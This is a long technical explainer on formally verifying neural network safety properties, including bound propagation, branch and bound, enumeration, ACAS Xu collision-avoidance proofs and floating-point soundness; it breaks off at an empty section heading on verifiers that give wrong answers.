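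The example has two linear regions, which meet where the five inputs add up to 4.95. Their vertices are the 32 corners of the domain and the five points with four inputs at 1 and the other at 0.95. The output is 1 − 0.05c at (1,1,1,1,1) and exactly 1 at the other 36 points. Testing these 37 points therefore proves the property for c = 10 and finds the failure for c = 40. It also finds the single-point failure for c = 20, which no grid of cell centers can do.

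The tester has to know where the ReLU switches on, but not the value of c. The list of vertices must also be complete. If the tester omits the corner (1,1,1,1,1), the other 36 tests pass for every value of c.

Some properties add their own kinks. ACAS Xu advises the action with the lowest score, so it avoids "clear of conflict" if at least one of the other four scores is lower. The margin is the largest of four differences, and the largest of several affine functions can be lower between the vertices than at any of them. For example, the larger of 0.4 − x and x − 0.6 is 0.4 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but −0.1 at x = 0.5. The tester therefore has to divide the region further wherever a different score becomes the lowest of the four.

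### How many linear regions there can be

Each ReLU in the first layer switches along a flat boundary. With n inputs and N such boundaries, the number of regions is at most the number of ways to choose n or fewer of the N boundaries. A layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs can create up to 2,369,936 regions. The next layer can divide each region in the same way, so the limit for five such layers is about 7 × 10³¹. A real network may have far fewer regions, but finding them all still takes work.

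A deep network with few neurons can have an enormous number of regions. The function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty layers, with 40 ReLUs in total, produce about a million pieces.

The domain itself can also have too many corners to test. A box around a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ corners, even before a ReLU divides it. Within a single linear region, linear programming can find the vertex with the lowest value without checking them all. Verifiers rely on this, so the number of regions is usually a greater obstacle for them than the number of vertices.

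### Exact results along lines and planes

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) avoids most of this growth by analyzing the network along a single line. Along the line, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses 0 at most once, at a point found by simple division. These crossings cut the line into pieces, and the method repeats this process on each piece for the next layer. Testing the network at the ends of the final pieces determines its output at every point on the line.

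A network with five layers of 50 ReLUs can divide a line into at most 51⁵ pieces, about 345 million. In practice, most ReLUs don't switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

Along the diagonal where all five inputs in the example are equal, the number going into the ReLU rises from −4.95 to 0.05, crossing 0 when the inputs reach 0.99. Three tests, at 0, 0.99 and 1, determine the output along the whole diagonal. For c = 40, the outputs are 1, 1 and −1. If the inputs come from the five sensors that always agree, this diagonal is the entire input domain, so for c = 10 the three tests certify the network.

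If the sensors can disagree, a result on one line certifies only that line. On the line from (0,0,0,0,0) to (1,1,1,1,0.9), the sum never exceeds 4.9 and the output is always 1, whatever the value of c. Even a million such lines have no volume in five dimensions, so extending their results to the inputs between them would again require something like a bound on L.

Computing a network's output exactly along a line is still much better than testing scattered points for finding unexpected behavior. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for an ACAS Xu network in a head-on encounter, varying the distance to the other aircraft. They found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn within a range where it otherwise advises a weak one. Sampled points on the same line had missed this stretch. By overlaying many lines, they also found positions behind the aircraft where the network may advise a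 weak left turn toward an intruder on the left.

*SyReNN* (2021) presents a tool that extends this analysis to flat two-dimensional regions, which it divides into polygons. A tester could use it to certify a controller with two inputs over its whole domain, or one with more inputs when all but two are held fixed. The tool uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results are exact only up to rounding.

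### Running every possible input

If the domain is finite and small enough, testing every input needs no bound on L and no knowledge of the weights. For the example network with readings in steps of 0.01, this takes 101⁵ tests, or just under three hours at a million tests a second. The c = 40 network fails 21 of them. The Lipschitz grid for this network also needs 101⁵ tests, by coincidence, but it finds only one failure because it tests the centers of cells instead of the readings themselves.

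Engineers can make a domain finite by rounding the inputs before they reach the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) does this for ACAS Xu. Its networks replace a table of scores that is too large to store on an aircraft, so the natural choice is to round each input to the nearest value in that table. The 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four values for each of two speeds give 860,672 possible inputs.

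Jia and Rinard trained two networks on an open-source version of the table. Running every input took 0.38 seconds for the smaller network and 0.87 seconds for the larger one. The networks gave the same advice as the table for 96.87% and 98.54% of the inputs, respectively. These rates are exact over the table because the test covered every input.

They also timed the verification of one safety property. ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes the network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Checking the 60 table entries within the property's limits took 0.002 seconds. But this check proves the property only for the network with rounding, while ReluVal proves it for the original network. The rounding step therefore has to remain in the deployed system, where it adds about 2% to the running time.

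Rounding can also move an input across the boundary of the range that a property covers. The property that Jia and Rinard timed covers intruders at angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, but their rounding turns −0.4 into about −0.471, which is outside that range. By their definition, a proof must check every table entry to which a relevant input can be rounded, so it must include the entries at −0.471 as well as those within the range.

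As with the digital sensors, the choice of steps can change whether the network is safe. Rounding can also make failures more common. If a rounding layer in front of the c = 40 network uses steps of 0.05, every reading above 0.975 becomes 1. The network then returns −1 whenever all five readings are that high, and the failure set is 120 times as large as without rounding.

Enumeration lets engineers run the tests on the hardware and software that they will deploy, so the results include any effects of floating-point rounding. It works for any type of network that can be run, but only if there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 8-bit grayscale images of 784 pixels.

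Even with few inputs, checking each piece of advice separately doesn't show whether a series of decisions keeps two aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) addresses this by rounding the state of the aircraft instead of the network's inputs. It works backward from the unsafe states to reduce the number of cases and concludes that the early networks are unsafe.

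## Proving regions and checking that they cover the domain

Verifiers prove a property one region at a time, using bounds on the output that hold throughout the region. The network is certified only if the proved regions together cover the entire domain. The number of regions needed depends largely on how tight the bounds are and how many inputs the network has.

### Interval bounds on the example network

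The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value after every step of the calculation. For the example network on its whole domain, the steps are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Each input | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the five inputs | 0 | 5 |
| Sum minus 4.95 | −4.95 | 0.05 |
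| After the ReLU | 0 | 0.05 |
| Output h(x) | 1 − 0.05c | 1 |

With c = 10, the output is at least 0.5 everywhere, so a single pass certifies the network. The proofs by testing in the previous section took at least 37 tests.

With c = 40, the pass bounds the output between −1 and 1. This doesn't settle whether the output is always greater than 0, because interval limits can be wider than the true range. The limit of −1 comes from setting every input to its highest value, so (1,1,1,1,1) is the natural input to test next, and the network does return −1 there. With c = 20, the lower limit is 0, so the pass again doesn't prove that the output is always greater than 0, and the same test finds the only failure.

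### When the limits are too wide

The limits above are exact because each input enters the calculation only once. The network

k(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

always returns 0.1, but an interval pass treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently. For x between 0 and 1, it combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second and gets a lower limit of 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9.

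Smaller pieces give tighter limits. On a piece of width w, the lower limit is 0.1 − w. Ten equal pieces are just too few to prove that the output is always greater than 0, because the lower limit on each is exactly 0. With 11 equal pieces, the lower limit on each is about 0.009, which is enough.

This remedy takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. If a network adds and subtracts such a ReLU for each of five inputs, the lower limit on a box with sides of length w is 0.1 − 5w. The proof then needs 51 pieces along each side, or 345 million boxes. Sometimes no number of pieces is enough. If we replace the constant 0.1 in k by 0, the output is always 0, so the property "at least 0" holds, but the lower limit from interval arithmetic on a piece of width w is −w, which is negative however small the piece is.

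Linear bounds avoid much of this waste. For each neuron, the verifier stores two linear expressions in the inputs instead of two numbers. One expression is never above the neuron's value, and the other is never below it. When x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs in k return x, so the verifier subtracts x from x, gets 0 and proves in one pass that the output is 0.1.

A ReLU that can be either on or off in the region needs an approximation. If its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

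αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper expression is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. For the example network, it works out as 0.01 times the sum of the inputs, so the output is at least 1 − 0.01c × (x₁ + … + x₅). With c = 40, this proves the property wherever the sum is below 2.5, which is half the domain, without any splitting.

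The lower limit computed for k depends on α. With x between −1 and 1, it is −0.9 if α is 0 or 1, and −0.4 if α is 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose name includes this α, searches for good values automatically. But even the best α leaves k undecided on this wider range, so the verifier has to split the problem.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with splitting, a method called branch and bound. It works as follows:

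1. Put the whole domain on a list of open pieces.
2. Take a piece from the list and calculate limits on the output there.
3. If the lower limit satisfies the property, the piece is proved.
4. If it doesn't, test an input in the piece, usually the one that the limits suggest as the worst. If that input fails, stop and report it.
5. If it passes, split the piece and put the parts on the list.

The property is proved once the list is empty. With interval bounds and halving, the verifier examines 31 pieces to prove the property for k on [0,1]. The first 15 are too wide for the bounds to prove it, and the last 16 are narrow enough.

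*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks that control physical systems, distinguishes two ways to split. An input split divides a box into smaller boxes. A neuron split separates the inputs that turn a chosen ReLU on from those that turn it off. For k with x between −1 and 1, one split at x = 0 is enough, because both ReLUs return 0 on one side and x on the other, so the output is 0.1 on both sides.

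*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small case with two inputs and a property that turns out to be false. The verifier estimates a margin of −2.1 for the whole problem, but its proposed counterexample passes when run through the network, so the alarm is false. Splitting on a ReLU gives two more false alarms. Splitting both halves gives four pieces. Two are proved, with margins of at least 0.4, one gives another false alarm, and the last contains a real counterexample.

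Their method, Oliva, first examines the pieces that look most likely to contain a counterexample. It settles this case with two fewer pieces, and on 690 problems with image classifiers it was up to 80 times faster than existing tools. The gains were largest for false properties, which makes sense because one counterexample ends the search, while a proof has to deal with every piece regardless of order.

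The choice of where to split can matter even more. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the simplest rule, halving the longest side of the box, and warns that splitting some sides tightens the limits far more than splitting others. If k had four extra inputs that didn't affect its output, halving only x would take 16 pieces, but always halving the longest side would take 65,536, because the verifier would also split the four irrelevant inputs.

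Neuron splits have the advantage that they must end, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is affine on that piece and linear programming finds its exact minimum. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of on and off, too many to list, but that the limits on each ReLU's input often show that it is always on or always off in the current piece. The verifier then doesn't need to split on it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the limits rule out a violation after only a few ReLUs are fixed, the verifier can discard every combination that includes those choices.

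Many combinations of on and off ReLUs also cannot occur for any input. A layer of 50 ReLUs has about 10¹⁵ combinations, but with five input variables at most 2,369,936 of them can occur, by the count of linear regions in the previous section.

### Checking that nothing is missing

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the whole problem contains a violation if and only if at least one of its pieces does. This is true only when the pieces together cover the whole domain, so anyone who receives a list of proved regions has to check that those regions cover it.

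Adding up the volumes of proved regions does not show that they cover the domain. The five proved regions from the first section each fill 95% of the domain, so their volumes add up to 475% of it, but they miss the corner where the c = 40 network fails. Even regions that don't overlap and whose volumes total 100% can miss individual points. For example, the network that returns the distance from x to 0.5 is positive for all x below 0.5 and for all x above it. Those two pieces have the same total length as the interval from 0 to 1, but they leave out x = 0.5, the only input where the output is 0. Verifiers avoid such gaps by including the boundary in both parts of a split.

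A record of the splits makes coverage easy to check. If the two parts of every split together contain the piece they came from, the final pieces together contain the domain. In the example, a verifier could split at x₁ = 0.95, then split the upper part at x₂ = 0.95, and so on through the five inputs. This gives six final pieces, the last of which is the cube at the corner, so an auditor needs to check only five splits and six proofs.

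If the boxes come without such a record, the auditor can cut the domain along every side of every box and check that each cell lies inside at least one box. For the five regions, this gives 32 cells, and the cell where all five inputs are high lies in none of the regions. With many boxes and many inputs, there are soon too many cells to check.

A piece counts as uncovered if the verifier ran out of time on it. If 999 pieces have proofs and one timed out, the result for the whole domain is "unknown", and a summary that reads "99.9% verified" is misleading because the network could still fail on the remaining piece. The engineer can give the verifier more time on that piece or try one that computes tighter bounds. The engineer can also put a simple check in front of the network that sends any input from the unproved piece to a fallback system. The certificate then covers a smaller domain, and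 the fallback needs its own safety argument.

Some methods don't aim to cover the domain. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups training inputs into clusters, and keeps dividing each cluster until all its members have the same label. It then uses a verifier to try to prove that the network gives this label throughout the region around each cluster. When the full proof fails, it may still be able to rule out one dangerous mistake, such as classifying a green traffic light as red. Because the regions are built around the training data, the proofs don't cover the inputs between them, and these gaps can be large where data is sparse.

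### What NP-completeness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to a problem in NP is easy to check, as a counterexample is here. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

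A construction based on 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a logical formula true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The term ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

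The network adds up one term of the first kind for each clause and one of the second kind for each variable. It returns 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, and a positive number otherwise. The property "the output is greater than 0" fails if and only if some choice of 0s and 1s makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true. The counterexamples are all isolated corners of the domain, like the failure of the c = 20 network.

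If the common belief is right, this result rules out a verifier that is both complete and fast on every network. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only when they had to, and found they could ignore many of them, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Earlier specialized tools handled only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer, while theirs proved properties of aircraft controllers with 300 ReLUs.

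The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables in a similar way. Half of the formulas have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools gave the right answer for all 100, so these random examples were not hard, even though they belong to a hard class of problems.

The construction also needs one input for each variable. With a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with layer width. The result therefore doesn't rule out certifying a controller with five sensors, although the number of regions can still be very large.

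Checking a proof can also be far more work than checking a counterexample, since most researchers doubt that every true property has a short proof.

### Tiling the states of the world

For a network that reads camera images, the set of real images is hard to describe in terms of pixels. Yang and Rinard avoid this problem by dividing up the situations in which the camera takes the images. In their case study, a camera stands above a straight road, and a network estimates the camera's sideways position and viewing angle from 32 × 32 pixel images. Although each image has 1,024 pixels, these two numbers determine what it shows. The position ranges from −40 to 40 units, where a unit is about 5 centimeters, and the angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees.

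The method divides the two-dimensional space of positions and angles into rectangular tiles. The range of correct answers for each tile is the range of positions or angles it contains. The method then calculates limits on every pixel over all the images the camera could take from that tile, and a verifier calculates limits on the network's output for any image within those pixel limits. Comparing the output limits with the range of correct answers gives an upper limit on the network's error in that tile.

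Suppose a tile covers positions from 10 to 10.5, and the network's estimates for its images lie between 9.8 and 10.9. The error is then at most 0.9, which would occur if the true position were 10 and the estimate 10.9. The largest of these limits across all the tiles is a limit on the error for every image in the specification. Yang and Rinard obtained a limit for the whole space this way, and showed that the network is accurate over the vast majority of it.

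The tiles have to be small because the method only compares ranges, so even a perfect network would get an error limit of 0.5 from the tile above. This road would need 38,400 tiles of half a unit by half a degree. If the camera's height could also vary, and we divided it into 200 steps, there would be 7.7 million tiles.

The boxes are also useful when the network is running. Every image the specification allows lies in at least one box, so an image that lies in none must show something the specification doesn't include. An image inside a box may still be outside the specification, because a box also contains many images the camera could never take. The certificate also depends on the model of the scene, which has a dark sky, evenly gray asphalt and no other vehicles.

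### Measuring how much of the domain is safe

A single counterexample shows little about how widespread the failures are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore try to list all the safe parts of the domain. In principle, branch and bound can do this exactly. The verifier keeps halving the boxes that contain both safe and failing inputs until every box is entirely safe or entirely failing, then adds up the volumes of the safe ones.

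The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The exact method also may never finish. In the c = 40 network, the boundary between safe and failing inputs, where the sum is 4.975, is slanted, so some boxes will straddle it however small they get. Marzari and colleagues accept an approximation made of boxes with sides at least a chosen length ε.

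To save time, ε-ProVe estimates the network's output range from samples instead of computing guaranteed limits. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box and treats the lowest and highest outputs as the range for the whole box. If the lowest output is safe, it lists the box as safe. If some outputs are safe and others are not, it splits the box. A range estimated from samples can be too narrow but never too wide, which is the opposite of a sound verifier's limits.

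At least a share R of a listed box is safe with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, where n is the number of samples, by the same formula as for random tests. A share of 99.9% and a confidence of 99% require 4,603 samples. With the c = 40 network, that many samples from the whole domain would almost certainly all return 1, and the method would list the entire domain as one safe box. At least 99.9% of the domain would in fact be safe, but the network would still return −1 at the corner. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network and only two samples, and call the region "completely safe". By their formula, two samples give only 2% confidence that at least 99% of the region is safe.

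A safe share thus has the same weaknesses as the bounds from random testing. It measures volume, which can be a poor guide to how often failures occur in use, as in the earlier case of the five agreeing sensors.

Engineers can also use the list of safe boxes to compare two networks that both have counterexamples, or to decide where to retrain. The boxes are only probably safe, so engineers could pass them to a sound verifier to prove them safe or find the failures that the samples missed.

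### The cost of complete proofs in 2026

Whole-domain proofs are practical for small control systems. In the cersyve benchmark, a network marks some states of a system as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof must cover a state space of two to six dimensions. Because it also covers the effect of each action on the next state, it can rule out failures that build up over a series of decisions, if the model of the system is accurate.

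The competition's certified-training benchmark is much harder, although each problem covers only a small box around one image. It uses six image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier. The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for five of the tools on both benchmarks.

| Tool | cersyve: proved | cersyve: counterexamples | Certified training: proved | Certified training: counterexamples | Certified training: unsolved |
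|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 49 |

Three tools solved all 12 cersyve problems, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for each proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a gradient search and then bound propagation, but never splits. It found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties, so the proofs here depended on splitting. Splitting mattered much less on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

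Solving every problem in a benchmark doesn't always cover a domain, even in few dimensions. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a flying robot with six state variables, and each of its 80 problems covers a randomly chosen ring of states. Two tools solved all 80 and proved 68 of the rings safe, but the rings weren't chosen to fill the space.

The benchmark's creator deliberately selected difficult certified-training problems. Before the competition, the creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer. The 60 competition problems include 18 of those timeouts and 18 problems that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds.

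A tool can get the top score on a competition benchmark without solving every problem. The tool with the most points on each benchmark gets 100, and there is no penalty for a timeout. α,β-CROWN therefore scored 100 on the certified training benchmark with 22 of the 60 problems unsolved.

Timeouts also affect the figures that developers publish for a network. One of the six classifiers labels 85.37% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 60.28% of the test images keep the correct label under every permitted change to the pixels. But 14.33% of the runs timed out, so the true share is at least 60.28% and could be as high as 74.61%.

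## How a certificate can still mislead

Even if a verifier proves a property throughout its stated domain, the system can still fail. The property may leave out what matters, the network may be only one part of the system, the deployed program may calculate differently from the network in the proof, or the verifier may have a bug. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance controller from the first section, is the best example because researchers have been proving properties of it since 2017.

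### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, its networks need less than 3 MB and replace a table of scores that takes up more than 2 GB.

The advice depends on seven quantities. The designers chose five fixed values for the previous advice and nine for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, then trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities (the distance, two angles and two speeds) as input and has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

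Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex. Each property covers one region of the input space.

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, four timeouts |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for one network, violated by 35 |
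| 3 and 4 | No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead | Each proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | A strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for one network |
| 7 | No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Timeout on one network |
| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or weak left if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was weak left | Violated by one network |
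| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in three other regions | Each proved for one network |

There were 130 proofs, 36 violations and five timeouts in total. The computation took about ten days, not counting the timeouts, and property 6 alone took 50 hours.

The violations had different causes. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The error was in the requirement rather than the networks. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy from the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the plan was to retrain the network. But retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proofs about that network would no longer apply.

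The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled every query within the 116-second limit. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries. If the 2017 results are all correct, the 20 queries that were new or had previously timed out resulted in nine proofs and 11 violations.

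These results cover only the regions named in the ten properties. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that *DeepSafe*'s developers also proved that an ACAS Xu network gives the expected advice throughout 125 regions, and ruled out particular wrong advice in another 52. They intended these results to help verify the whole system.

### The networks in simulated flight

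Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in response. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed both together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They favored the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

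An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft carrying the system flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at up to 1,200 feet per second.

Bak and Tran search backward from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into pieces according to the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, the latest advice, and whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces.
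2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion are linear and can be solved exactly in reverse.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid state. Discard the states in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can lead to that piece. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, the search has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

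This method is exact for a system that rounds its state before passing it to the networks. Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding to check whether the original system has the same problem. If the aircraft no longer collide, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a collision even without rounding. In one case, the system's own aircraft is slow and starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range, but this is too late. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's straight path. The system then commands a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

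In a third case, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision. Even a network that is continuous in all its inputs can change its advice abruptly here, because the input jumps.

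Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved in about 32 minutes that the system with rounding has no collisions. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.

The proof doesn't cover the system without rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 1,200 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

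### What earlier simulations and proofs had shown

Before anyone verified the networks, developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which were drawn from a statistical model of real flights and included sensor noise. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. Developers usually compare this risk with the risk without the system, so a system can do well overall and still cause some collisions, like the one where the intruder approaches from behind.

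Bak and Tran also simulated encounters under their own assumptions, drawing the starting states uniformly from the operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the vertical separation shrinking.

| | Same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
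| Highest own speed in a simulated collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Highest own speed in a collision from the backward search | 882 | 964 |

With the separation shrinking, at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collision. A tester who ran a single batch would probably have seen no collisions in 1.5 million encounters. The 95% bound from the section on random testing would then be two collisions per million encounters. That bound would be correct, since the simulated rate is about one in 21 million, but the tester would learn nothing from it about the collisions at higher speeds.

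Others had already tried to include the aircraft's motion in their proofs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argued that a safety guarantee requires this and demonstrated it on simplified systems. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported the first sound guarantees for the overall ACAS Xu system, but its proof was incomplete.

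One earlier proof covered a simpler horizontal system with the aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. It needed 74 million pieces and 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method also proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at those two speeds, with rounding, in about a minute. Both proofs can be correct even though ACAS Xu causes collisions, because the collisions happen at other speeds.

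### Combining a proof about the network with one about the system

A proof about a network alone is still useful if someone also proves that the property it establishes is enough to keep the system safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents Mosaic, a verifier that supports this approach. An engineer first proves which actions are safe in each state, using a logic for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Mosaic then only has to show that the network always chooses one of those actions.

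The verifier therefore doesn't have to simulate the motion step by step, and the result holds for unlimited time. The paper applies this to ACAS networks for level flight. It also describes a controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. Unlikely wind disturbances could make it fail, which the researchers discovered only through verification.

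Such a proof still relies on a model of the physical system. The flying-robot benchmark from the previous section replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the robot's motion. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but a proof of stability then applies only to the approximation. Extending it to the real robot would require a bound on the approximation error.

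The verified network can also differ from the one in use. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on database indexes, where one network selects which of several others to use. Many verifiers can't handle this selection step, so the benchmark's creators trained a single larger network to do the same job. A proof about the larger network is useful for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't certify the original index.

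### Real numbers and floating-point programs

The proofs so far have mostly treated a network as a function of real numbers. But a deployed program rounds its intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the output. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

As the first section showed, the precision of the arithmetic decides whether the c = 20 network passes a test at its corner. The order of operations matters too. Suppose an engineer moves the weight of 20 into the first layer, so that the network computes 1 − ReLU(20x₁ + … + 20x₅ − 99). With real numbers, the function is unchanged. The table shows what each version returns at the corner (1,1,1,1,1), where the exact output is 0.

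| Version | 32-bit output | 64-bit output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about −4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Weight moved into the first layer | 0 | 0 |

Only the original version in 64-bit arithmetic passes the test "greater than 0". A proof for one of these four programs doesn't automatically apply to the others.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't make it practically sound, because the deployed program still rounds.

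Interval arithmetic can be practically sound if the verifier knows the deployed program's precision, rounding rules and order of addition. The verifier adds in the same order, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. But that order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. When many processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

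Szász and colleagues prove that when a sum can be computed in any order, the interval calculated for one order can miss a result that another order produces. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard. Verifiers that use linear bounds have the same problem, because for a plain sum their method reduces to interval arithmetic.

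To test this in practice, they built image classifiers whose behavior depends on the computing environment. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and only 0.11% at another. They tried eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All eight failed to detect the dependence on precision. All eight also failed to detect dependence on the order of operations in the hardest network built to have it, though they all detected it in the easiest.

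Szász and colleagues designed these networks to exploit rounding, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks behave this way. The results matter most to a buyer who receives both a network and its certificate from an untrusted supplier.

A proved margin larger than any possible rounding error solves the problem. For the c = 10 network, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes the output by less than 0.0001, regardless of the order of addition. The real-number proof gives a minimum output of 0.5, so the deployed program is safe too. This argument requires a bound on the rounding error of the particular network, because large weights that nearly cancel can magnify small errors enough to exceed a margin that looks generous.

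Another option is to restrict the deployment environment. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about that environment, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses evenly spaced numbers and makes rounding error easier to bound.

The competition's organizers face the same issue when they check counterexamples. They require the input to meet its conditions exactly. They also ignore the output that a tool reports and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. This makes the decision reproducible, but a valid counterexample shows only that the network fails when ONNX Runtime runs it.

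### Verifiers that give wrong answers

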